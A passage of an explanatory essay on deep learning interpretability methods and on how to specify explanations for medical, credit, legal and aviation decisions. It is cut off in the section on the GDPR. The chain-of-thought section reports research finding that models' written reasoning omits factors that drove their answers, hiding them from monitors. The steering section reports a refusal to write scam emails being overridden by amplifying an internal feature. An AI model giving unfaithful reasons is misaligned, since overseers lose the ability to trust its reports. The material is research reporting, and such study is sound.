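# Using interpretability outputs in high-stakes decisions and in public demonstrations of deep learning models

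## What interpretability outputs are and how they are made

A deep learning model passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units (neurons), and its behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the model file can read these numbers, but will usually learn nothing from them about why the model gave a certain result. An interpretability output is anything people produce to show how such a model works or why it gave a result, such as a colored overlay on an X-ray, a list of similar past patients, an artificial image that strongly activates one neuron, or a paragraph of reasons. It becomes an explanation when someone offers it to a person as the reason for a model's result.

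*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) sorts early work on these outputs by purpose (understanding models, debugging them, choosing between them, and teaching how they work) and by audience (developers, technically minded users, and non-experts). *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (Choo and Liu, 2018) describes the lack of explanations as a major drawback in critical decisions, such as those in precision medicine and law enforcement. A developer who doubts a visualization can change the input and run the model again, but a doctor with a patient waiting or someone reading a company's website usually can't.

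### A radiologist and a public audience

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, asked 18 readers at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, to look for pneumothorax (air in the space around a lung) on 125 chest X-rays. The readers ranged from first-year radiographers to board-certified radiologists. They read every X-ray twice, a month apart. The second time, they had commercial software that marked the suspicious area, named the abnormality, and added a heat map and a likelihood between 1 and 100 percent. The readers still rated each X-ray themselves, from 0 for "definitely no" to 4 for "definitely yes".

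The software alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.965, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Junior radiographers scored 0.607 unaided and 0.837 with the software. Every group improved with the software, but none matched its score alone, which suggests that people rejected some correct findings. This is called under-reliance, while over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. It is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the heat map, because no readers used the software without it.

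A public demonstration presents a model's workings to a large, mostly non-expert audience. In a well-known example, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic put a version of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours in May 2024, after strengthening one internal pattern that is active when the model processes a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic wrote that it wanted people to see the impact of its interpretability work, and that finding and altering such patterns made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* post invited a similar audience to blend pictures of what different neurons respond to, including one that "seems to detect lizard eyes".

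The radiologist can check the finding fairly well using the film, the patient's record, and a CT scan if she orders one. But she can't easily check the heat map, because nothing on her screen shows whether the red area drove the model's score. Visitors to Golden Gate Claude could type anything, which is more than most demonstrations allow, but they could not inspect the model or the millions of patterns the company had not altered.

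Errors in high-stakes decisions and in public demonstrations also cause different harms. A missed pneumothorax can kill an identifiable patient within hours. A misleading demonstration causes no immediate injury, but it can leave many thousands of people with a wrong idea of how well anyone understands these models, and nobody follows up to correct it.

How outputs are selected matters just as much. Clinical software attaches a heat map to every film it receives, so over several months a radiologist will see heat maps that fail. A company preparing a demonstration picks one or a few patterns out of millions, and these can be real but unrepresentative of the rest.

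### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did, and plausible if it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers have often confused the two, and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge then has a false belief about the model and a reason to feel sure of it.

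Jacovi and Goldberg also construct a case in which an explanation is useful but unfaithful. A system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the meaningful highlights more and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer. They conclude that human judgments of an explanation's quality measure plausibility, and that neither these judgments nor users' performance can test faithfulness.

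This affects how to read studies of acceptance. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten nuclear medicine radiologists from eight UK institutions staged lung cancers with a simulated AI system, and all three kinds of explanation tested made them more willing to adopt it. This finding is about the explanations' plausibility, and it would have been the same if they had been well written but made up.

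An implausible explanation is sometimes more useful than a plausible one. Suppose a model has learned to recognize a disease from the mark that a particular hospital prints on its X-rays, because that hospital treats most of the severe cases. The mark is a shortcut cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it. A faithful heat map would highlight the mark and look absurd, while a plausible one would highlight the lung and falsely reassure viewers that the model was using valid evidence.

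The methods in the rest of this section produce outputs for models not designed to be understood. Most of these outputs are post hoc explanations, meaning that they are produced after the fact. The alternative is an interpretable model, whose actual decision rule a person can follow, such as a short points score. Models that decide by comparing inputs with stored prototypes, or by using named concepts, have the same aim. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be verified. For example, researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to mix information from different words, as inherently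 interpretable, but later work cast doubt on that.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation a person can understand is far smaller than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. That question is also more useful to someone with a single decision to make.

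### Heatmaps: input gradients and Grad-CAM

An attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. An attribution drawn over an image, usually in colors from blue to red, is called a heatmap or saliency map.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any one image $I_0$ a straight-line approximation will do, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient: the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes,

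$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every pixel. The method then takes their absolute values, keeps the largest across the color channels at each pixel, and draws the result.

Such a map marks only the pixels where the smallest change would move the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to coincide with the object, and often they roughly do, but that doesn't mean these pixels produced the score. Because the signs have been dropped, the map also can't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

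Another weakness of gradient maps is that, for an image containing a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) avoided this in *Grad-CAM* by using deeper layers of the network. Each layer of a convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image a pattern occurs. Feature maps in later layers respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still show roughly where those patterns are.

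Grad-CAM takes the last such stack. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, it computes how the score changes with every cell of every feature map $A^k$, and averages those slopes over the $Z$ cells of the map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the maps, each times its weight, and sets every negative value to zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

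$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

A case with two maps of four cells each is small enough to do by hand. Let the first map have weight 0.5 and the second weight −0.2, so that the second pattern counts against the class:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.6\\-0.2&1.0\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

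The picture shows two warm cells and two blank ones. The top right cell is blank even though its value was −0.6, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.5 beside it. The network had detected evidence against the class there, but the cell looks the same as it would if there had been no evidence.

The ReLU made sense for Selvaraju and colleagues because they wanted to locate the dog. Negative regions probably belong to the cat, and the maps located objects less well without the ReLU. But a radiologist who wants to know whether there is a pneumothorax needs the evidence against one as well as the evidence for it.

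The averaging also discards other information. A feature map that raises the score in one corner and lowers it equally in another gets a weight of zero and drops out. The result is also coarse. For two common networks of the time, the grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Software then stretches the grid smoothly over the image, and this interpolation produces soft contours that look like a careful outline of something.

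### Integrated gradients and SHAP

Input gradients and Grad-CAM both measure slopes at the given input. This fails when the network's score has levelled off and further change to the input makes no difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient attributes none of the output to $x$, although only $x$ could have produced it.

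Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline: an input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the slopes along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from baseline to input and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral.

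The choice of baseline affects the attributions more than the finished picture shows. Air appears dark on an X-ray, so a pneumothorax does too. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is close to zero for dark pixels, so they get little credit however much the network relied on them.

Sundararajan and colleagues deliberately designed integrated gradients to give the same attributions for any two networks that have the same output for every input, however different the networks are inside. This keeps incidental implementation details from affecting the attributions. It also means that integrated gradients can describe how outputs depend on inputs, but not the mechanism in between.

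SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is more common for tables of data, such as loan applications. It starts from a base value, the model's average prediction, and divides the difference between that and the actual prediction among the input variables. Suppose a model gives applicants a 0.60 chance of repaying on average, and gives one applicant 0.35. SHAP might assign −0.20 to income, −0.10 to payment history and +0.05 to years in the job, which add up to the difference of −0.25.

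The division comes from game theory, where Shapley values share out a team's winnings among its players. Add the variables one at a time, note how much the expected prediction moves as each one arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. For $M$ variables in a set $F$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\Big[f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\Big],$$

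where $f_x(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the variables in $S$. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that simply add up one number per variable, this is the only one with three properties: the numbers sum to the prediction, a missing variable gets nothing, and a variable's share never falls when the model changes so as to depend on it more. LIME, an older method that fits a small linear model to the big model's behavior near one input, has the same additive form, but with its usual settings it doesn't satisfy all three.

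The proof is solid, but computing $f_x(S)$ is difficult. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, so software works from a sample. To estimate what a model would predict without knowing someone's age, the usual shortcut is to fill in ages from other people as if age were independent of everything else. That can create a 20-year-old with 30 years in the job. The training data included no such person, so the model's output for him may be arbitrary, but it still goes into the average. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that combining values from different people in this way could produce artifacts.

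Two respected attribution methods can disagree even when both are computed exactly. For example, a lender might score applicants by the lower of two ratings, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, so an applicant with an income rating of 1 and a repayment rating of 3 scores 1. With zero as the reference point for both ratings, integrated gradients give income all the credit, because income is the lower rating all along the straight line from zero to the applicant's ratings. Shapley values give each rating half the credit, because they average over both orders of adding the ratings, and in each order the score rises from 0 to 1 only when the second rating is added. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the mathematical example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. I think people who read such scores as measurements under-appreciate this.

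 An applicant would get a different letter depending on which method the lender had installed.

### Similar cases

Doctors often reason from similar past cases, and retrieval software imitates this by finding such cases. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) tested a Siemens product for interstitial lung diseases, a varied group of conditions that inflame and scar the lung. The radiologist draws a region on a CT scan, and a neural network turns it into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. The developers trained the network to give nearby embeddings to regions with the same disease pattern and distant embeddings to regions with different patterns. The software then searches more than 800 CT cases, covering 78 diagnoses, and lists the closest first.

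In 45 of 61 searches, the top result shared at least one CT pattern with the region the reader had drawn. The proportion rose from 14 of 18 searches in one session to 14 of 15 in a later one, and Böttcher and colleagues think the most likely cause is a change in where readers drew the regions.

A retrieved case shows only that the network used for retrieval placed two images close together. If a separate network makes the diagnosis, the similar cases do not show why it gave its answer. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that takes the embedding from the diagnosing network itself and lets the nearest training examples vote on the prediction. If five neighbors have equal votes and four of them are malignant, the prediction is 0.8, and those five cases fully account for it. However, they account for the result of the vote, which replaces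 the original network's last step.

What counts as "similar" also depends on what one wants to know. In *Mind the gap*, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) point out that diagnosis calls for a similar shape and a confirmed pathology, while monitoring a treatment calls for a similar change in volume over time, and that current systems reduce all of this to a single measure of distance. They also write that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology, which seems to conflict with the product name and version number that Böttcher and colleagues report. For tissue slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) likewise names the quality of the embedding as a limit on the whole approach.

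### Feature visualization

The methods so far concern one input. Feature visualization concerns the network: it produces an image that strongly activates some chosen part of it, whether a neuron, a whole layer or the score for a class. Simonyan and colleagues did this for classes by looking for the image that maximizes

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2,$$

where the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. The procedure resembles training turned around. The weights stay fixed, and the optimizer adjusts the image.

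Without constraints, optimizing an image to activate a neuron produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, describes the result as a kind of optical illusion for neural networks, full of fine patterns that strongly activate the neuron but never occur in real life. To get recognizable images, researchers penalize fine detail, shift and rotate the image slightly at every step, or keep it close to what a second model has learned about natural photographs. The last method gives the most realistic images but makes it unclear how much of each image came from the network under study and how much from the second model.

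A single genuine picture can still mislead viewers about what a neuron responds to. One neuron in *Feature Visualization* seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the optimizer had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. Real photographs supported this description, including one of a spoon with about the right color and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. A caption in the article also discloses that the directions shown (combinations of neurons) "were hand-picked for interpretability", which an audience could not tell from the pictures alone.

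The simpler alternative is to search a dataset for the real images that most activate a neuron. This gives more variety, but it can't separate what activates the neuron from what tends to appear in the same images.

### Reasons written by a language model

The reasons a language model writes for its answer are the easiest interpretability outputs to read because they are in plain English. The model generates them like any other text, one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. They can influence the answer only if the model writes them before it, as a chain of thought.

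In the notation of *Position* (2026), a model given a prompt $p$ draws a chain of thought $c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$ and then an answer $a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid p, c)$. The answer depends on both the prompt and the chain, so something in the prompt can affect the answer directly without appearing in the chain.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the multiple-choice options. The models' answers changed, but their stated reasoning gave no sign of why. Models that write long chains of thought before responding do better, but they are still not entirely faithful, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work on reasoning that looks faithful but leaves out a key factor, so that someone monitoring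 the model would miss it.

Another design trains a separate component on explanations written by people, so it learns to write explanations that sound like good reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this design favors plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

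### Internal features and steering

In SHAP, a feature is an input variable, such as income. In research on the internals of networks, a feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to something a person can name. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because each one helps represent many concepts. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic used dictionary learning, which finds patterns that recur across many contexts, to extract millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A few active features can stand in for a long list of neuron activations. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

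Steering means changing the strength of a feature and observing the effect on the model's behavior. Golden Gate Claude was a public demonstration of steering. Steering gives better evidence than a picture of what activates a feature, because it shows that the feature can cause a change in behavior. Anthropic also found a feature that is active when the model reads scam emails. The model normally refuses to write a scam email, but it complied when Anthropic turned the feature up far enough.

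Steering shows what a feature can do at an artificial strength, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. Anthropic notes, for example, that the presence of a flattery feature means only that the model could flatter. The company also wrote that its features were a small subset of the concepts in the model, that finding a full set would take far more computation than training the model did, and that having the features does not reveal how the model uses them. Attribution graphs are an attempt to show that use by tracing how features influence one another. In May 2026, it was still unclear which features will steer a model at all. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported results on this question but asked readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

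## Deciding what an explanation has to establish

A gradient map, a list of similar cases and a written reason give different kinds of information about a model. Anyone who needs an explanation should therefore write down what it has to establish before choosing a method, but people often choose the method first.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes a model used at a Norwegian hospital to predict a child's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The study followed the developers for 18 months after they finished training the model. The hospital's researchers tried several explanation methods, but none satisfied the clinicians. The clinicians came to trust the model once they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and a simple graph of the predictions was enough for that. Only three clinicians and nine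 infants took part, and the developers could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so there is no evidence yet that the graph would improve decisions.

Software engineers have templates for writing down this kind of requirement. Sporsem and colleagues describe one with four questions: who receives the explanation, what it covers, in what situation, and who or what provides it. These are a good start, but a developer could answer all four for a heat map that nobody can check or act on. For a high-stakes decision, a specification should answer six:

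1. Which decision will the explanation affect?
2. Who will use it, and how much time and training do they have?
3. What must be true of the model for the explanation to be right?
4. How much of that can the user check?
5. What may the user do in response?
6. What does each kind of error cost, including a wrong explanation of a correct result?

People tend to answer the third question too vaguely. They say, for example, that "the model looked at the lung", which could hardly turn out to be false. A more specific answer is that "covering the marked area would bring the score below the alert threshold", which anyone who can run the model can test and might find to be false.

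### Five jobs for an explanation

**Checking one prediction.** A doctor deciding whether to rely on a model's result needs evidence that people who see the explanation catch more of the model's errors without rejecting more of its correct results. Moshkovitz and colleagues note in *Position* that faithfulness may not be necessary when the user only wants to know whether to rely on an output. The highlighted punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example would serve this purpose well. Alternatively, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes replacing the single recommendation with evidence for and against several diagnoses. This takes more effort from the doctor, so it suits decisions that allow some time.

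Developers and auditors looking for a fault in a model have time, access to the model and many cases. They need faithful outputs, because the fault may be something nobody expected. They also need evidence that the method reveals deliberately planted faults and doesn't suggest faults where there are none. Even with that evidence, a heat map that highlights a hospital's printed mark on a film only suggests that the model relies on the mark. To confirm it, the auditor has to remove the mark from many films and see whether the model's scores change.

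**Contesting a decision.** A rejected applicant wants to know whether the decision was wrong and what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the result. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a traveler who would have caught the train by arriving 15 minutes earlier. A lender can verify such a statement by changing the application and running the model again, although this reveals little about the model's mechanism. *Position* warns that a faithful counterfactual can be useless if it involves something people can't change, such as age or race. It is useless as advice, but an applicant who suspects discrimination would want to know if a different age or race would have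 changed the result.

Accident investigators depend on what someone recorded at the time. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for records that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, the system's interactions with its user, and any unexpected behavior that helps explain the accident. Airborne systems should keep these records in memory that can survive a crash. The stored input and the exact version of the model are more useful than a heat map from the moment of the accident, because investigators can use them to run tests that nobody had thought of before.

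The audience for a public demonstration usually has no decision to make and no way to check what it is shown. Phillips and colleagues point out that a neuroscience professor will describe a new finding in detail to a colleague and much more simply to friends. Leaving out detail is fine as long as the simple version is still true. The audience also needs to know how many examples the presenters looked at, how they chose the ones on display, and what the others were like.

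### What clinicians want to know

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, asked 46 radiologists and trainees in one metropolitan area 30 questions. Forty-two said explainability was necessary for trusting a model, but most also said they might use a model without explanations if it consistently matched radiologists. Respondents ranked a model's performance first, its confidence second, and the quality of its explanations third. These answers are hard to reconcile, but the ranking is probably the better guide because respondents had to weigh the three against each other.

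If a model contradicted their diagnosis, 26 doctors would study its explanation, and only three would not trust the model's diagnosis at all. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could then lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Preferences varied with experience. Heat maps appealed to 79% of senior radiologists and 65% of trainees. Standardized scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS scale for breast imaging, appealed to 86% of the seniors and none of the trainees. The survey included only about 14 seniors, so these percentages could easily change in a larger one. Half of the seniors thought an explainable model would be better at revealing bias in its data, and the other half were unsure.

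*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use a result and what to do next. The clinicians also said they had little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors. If the specification for an explanation doesn't state what the user may do in response, it therefore omits what these clinicians cared about most.

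### Medicine, credit, courts and aviation

In medical imaging, explanations mainly help an expert check a single prediction against other evidence. Hospitals also need to look for shortcut cues, which individual radiologists are badly placed to do because a single heat map highlighting a chest drain looks like an oddity, and the pattern emerges only over hundreds of films.

A loan applicant has only the lender's letter to explain the decision. Phillips and colleagues call this a declarative explanation: the system always gives its reasons in the same form, and the recipient can't ask a different question. Applicants can check facts about themselves, such as their recorded income, but not how the model used them. A wrong explanation can do harm long after the decision. An applicant wrongly told that her debts counted against her may spend a year paying them off, only to be refused again for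 the real reason. Lenders also have legal duties to give reasons.

Forensic examiners can look at the evidence themselves, but an explanation may influence how they look. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a face examiner learns from an algorithm which parts of two faces are useful for comparison. This helps if the explanation is accurate but can lead to a wrong decision if it isn't. As a precaution, examiners could record their own comparison before seeing the explanation. In court, the defense has to be able to contest the result, which means running the system on other images. If only the prosecution's expert can do that, the explanation adds little to the expert's testimony.

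In aviation, the explanation a crew needs depends on what the system does and how much time they have. EASA sees no need for new kinds of explanation when a system merely improves what the crew already sees, such as a traffic display. A recommendation to divert does need an explanation, because the crew has to judge it. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, since this affects how the aircraft flies. When time is critical, an immediate explanation has no benefit, so it can come afterwards. Pilots who have learned in training how a system works can often infer the reasons for what it does. The same should hold for a driver who has seconds to take back control of an automated car.

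EASA also wants developers to ensure that explanations are valid. It states this objective in one sentence and, unlike for many of its other objectives, suggests no way to meet it. This is the biggest gap in the guidance for someone about to rely on an explanation.

The rules are still changing. EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which would extend it to operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that approved organizations may not need to qualify an AI tool if they fully and independently verify its outputs. Verification can reduce the need for an explanation in other sectors too.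 For example, a radiologist can check the software's result by reading every film before opening it, though she saves little time that way.

### Why published methods rarely come with a specification

Research papers give buyers limited help. For *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% as proposing new methods and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining their objective and 11% as including a user study.

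The large figures are more reliable than the small ones. The researchers checked 25 of the more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of those 25. If the language model were wrong 12% of the time on every question, it would report "yes" for about 12% of papers even on something no paper had done. Both 11% figures could therefore be far off. The language model also recorded only what papers claimed, and the sample left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

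The second part of *Position* reports a survey of 43 people. Nine had used only interpretable models, so the main analysis covers the other 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen of them (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number struggled to explain results to end users. About half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because it was backed by rigorous research. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and most of those people assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Even so, three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful.

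Around 70% of the 34 respondents worked in academia, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to reply. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ±16 percentage points on the 44.1% figure. The survey is good evidence that the problem is common among researchers, but it can't show how common it is in hospitals or banks.

Moshkovitz and colleagues identify four challenges:

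- **Definitions.** Researchers don't agree on what an explanation is, and many methods have settings with no clear meaning. LIME, for example, requires a choice of neighborhood around the input, but it is unclear what aspect of the explanation this choice should control.
- **Properties.** Faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient. A heat map may correctly mark a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, and still not help her assess the risk or decide what to do.
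- **Evaluation.** Researchers tend to treat mathematical guarantees, automatic scores and trials with people as separate subjects. The paper recommends checking first whether an automatic score predicts how well people do on a specific task.
- **Applications.** Many methods provide information without establishing who can act on it. A doctor may want to stop a model from using chest drains as evidence but have no authority to retrain it.

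The paper also responds to three objections. The first is that existing methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should discard them and explore new ones. The paper replies that foundations include goals and tests that future methods would also have to meet. The second is that informal methods produce useful results sooner. The reply, that neglecting foundations is short-sighted, is rather weak, because most of the survey's respondents had found informal use helpful. The third is that deep learning also succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. The paper replies, much more convincingly, that deep learning researchers could see performance improving on shared benchmarks, while explanation research has no such signal. The paper does not call for a pause in developing methods, and it mainly criticizes methods that promise to help users rather than basic research on how models work.

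### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in the conditions it was built for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

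Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness and separate from decision accuracy, so an explanation can be true or false whether or not the decision is correct. Knowledge limits concern the system itself. A bird classifier should report that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple, and that it can't identify the bird when the picture is too blurry.

The principles leave most of the difficult choices open. The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, and the report doesn't specify what level of confidence would be sufficient. Phillips and colleagues wrote that measures of explanation accuracy were still being developed and might not be universal. They noted that a detailed explanation can be accurate but hard to follow, and a short one clear but incomplete, but they didn't say how to balance the two. They accepted that some AI systems may not need explanations, without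 specifying which, and they didn't cover how people use a system after deployment. In 2021, they knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its outputs. Chatbots now do this easily, but their answers can be as unfaithful as any other reasons a language model writes.

### A specification for a chest X-ray tool

Suppose a hospital wants software that detects pneumothorax and draws a heat map on each film. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas, 2026) describes a known problem with such models, which is that some have relied on the chest drains doctors use to treat the condition. A model like this could do well on patients who already have a drain and miss the untreated ones who need help. The specification might look like this:

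| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to order an urgent CT scan for an adult in the emergency department after a frontal chest X-ray. |
| User | The radiologist on call, who has a few minutes per film and no training in machine learning. |
| What the heat map means | The score depends mainly on the marked area, and covering it would bring the score below the alert threshold. The map is no evidence that the rest of the film is normal. |
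| What the user can check | The finding, using the film, earlier films and a CT scan, and whether the marked area is over a drain or label. She cannot check whether the map is faithful, so the hospital must test this before buying the software. |
| What the user may do | Read the film first, then open the result. Overrule the software in either direction and note why. Report maps that mark drains or labels. Never treat a patient because of the map alone. |
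| Cost of errors | A missed pneumothorax can be fatal. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan or, at worst, an unnecessary drain. A misleading map can talk the radiologist out of a correct reading or make her trust later results too much. |
| When to give no result | Children's films, side views, and films of poor quality. |
| Evidence before use | Accuracy on patients without drains at hospitals that supplied no training data, a test of faithfulness, and a trial comparing radiologists who see the score alone with radiologists who see the score and the map. |
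| Records | The film, software version, score and map, and the radiologist's reading before and after seeing them. |

The costs determine when the heat map can matter at all. Suppose the hospital considers one missed pneumothorax as bad as 20 unnecessary scans, and let $p$ be the radiologist's probability that the patient has one. Counting only these two costs, skipping the scan has an expected cost of $20p$, and ordering it has an expected cost of $1-p$. She should order the scan when

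$$20p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%.$$

A heat map changes her decision only if it moves her estimate across that line. If she already thinks a pneumothorax is 60% likely, a convincing map over the lung makes no difference, because she would order the scan anyway. A map over a drain would have to bring her estimate below 5%, which is unlikely. The map matters most for films she considers probably normal, so the trial needs many of them. If the map doesn't help with those films, the hospital can switch it off and keep using the score.

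The hospital should also plan for disagreement between methods. If a second attribution method marks a different part of the film, the radiologist may be tempted to believe whichever one fits her reading. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns against this and recommends consulting the validation data, raising the discrepancy with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judging the film independently. At night the radiologist can only judge the film independently, so the specification should name the person who will follow up on her report in the morning.

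## Explanations that the law requires

A specification like the hospital's also has to meet any legal duty to explain. Some laws require the model's actual basis for a result, some require reasons a person can act on, and others require only enough information for a professional to use the software properly. None of the laws below mentions heat maps or attribution scores, so whether either would be enough depends on who must explain, to whom, and what the explanation must include.

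| Rule | Who explains to whom | What the explanation must cover | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever makes a fully automated decision, to the person concerned | How the system used her data to reach the result | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the organization and staff using it | How to interpret and oversee the output | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
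| AI Act, Article 86 | Organization using a high-risk system, to the person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, but probably not to existing systems |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender, to the applicant | The specific principal reasons | In force |
| US medical device law | Software vendor, to the clinician | The basis of each recommendation | A condition for avoiding device regulation |
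| Proposed US evidence rule 707 | Party using machine output, to the judge | Why the output is reliable | Not in force |

### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of an online credit application. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation.

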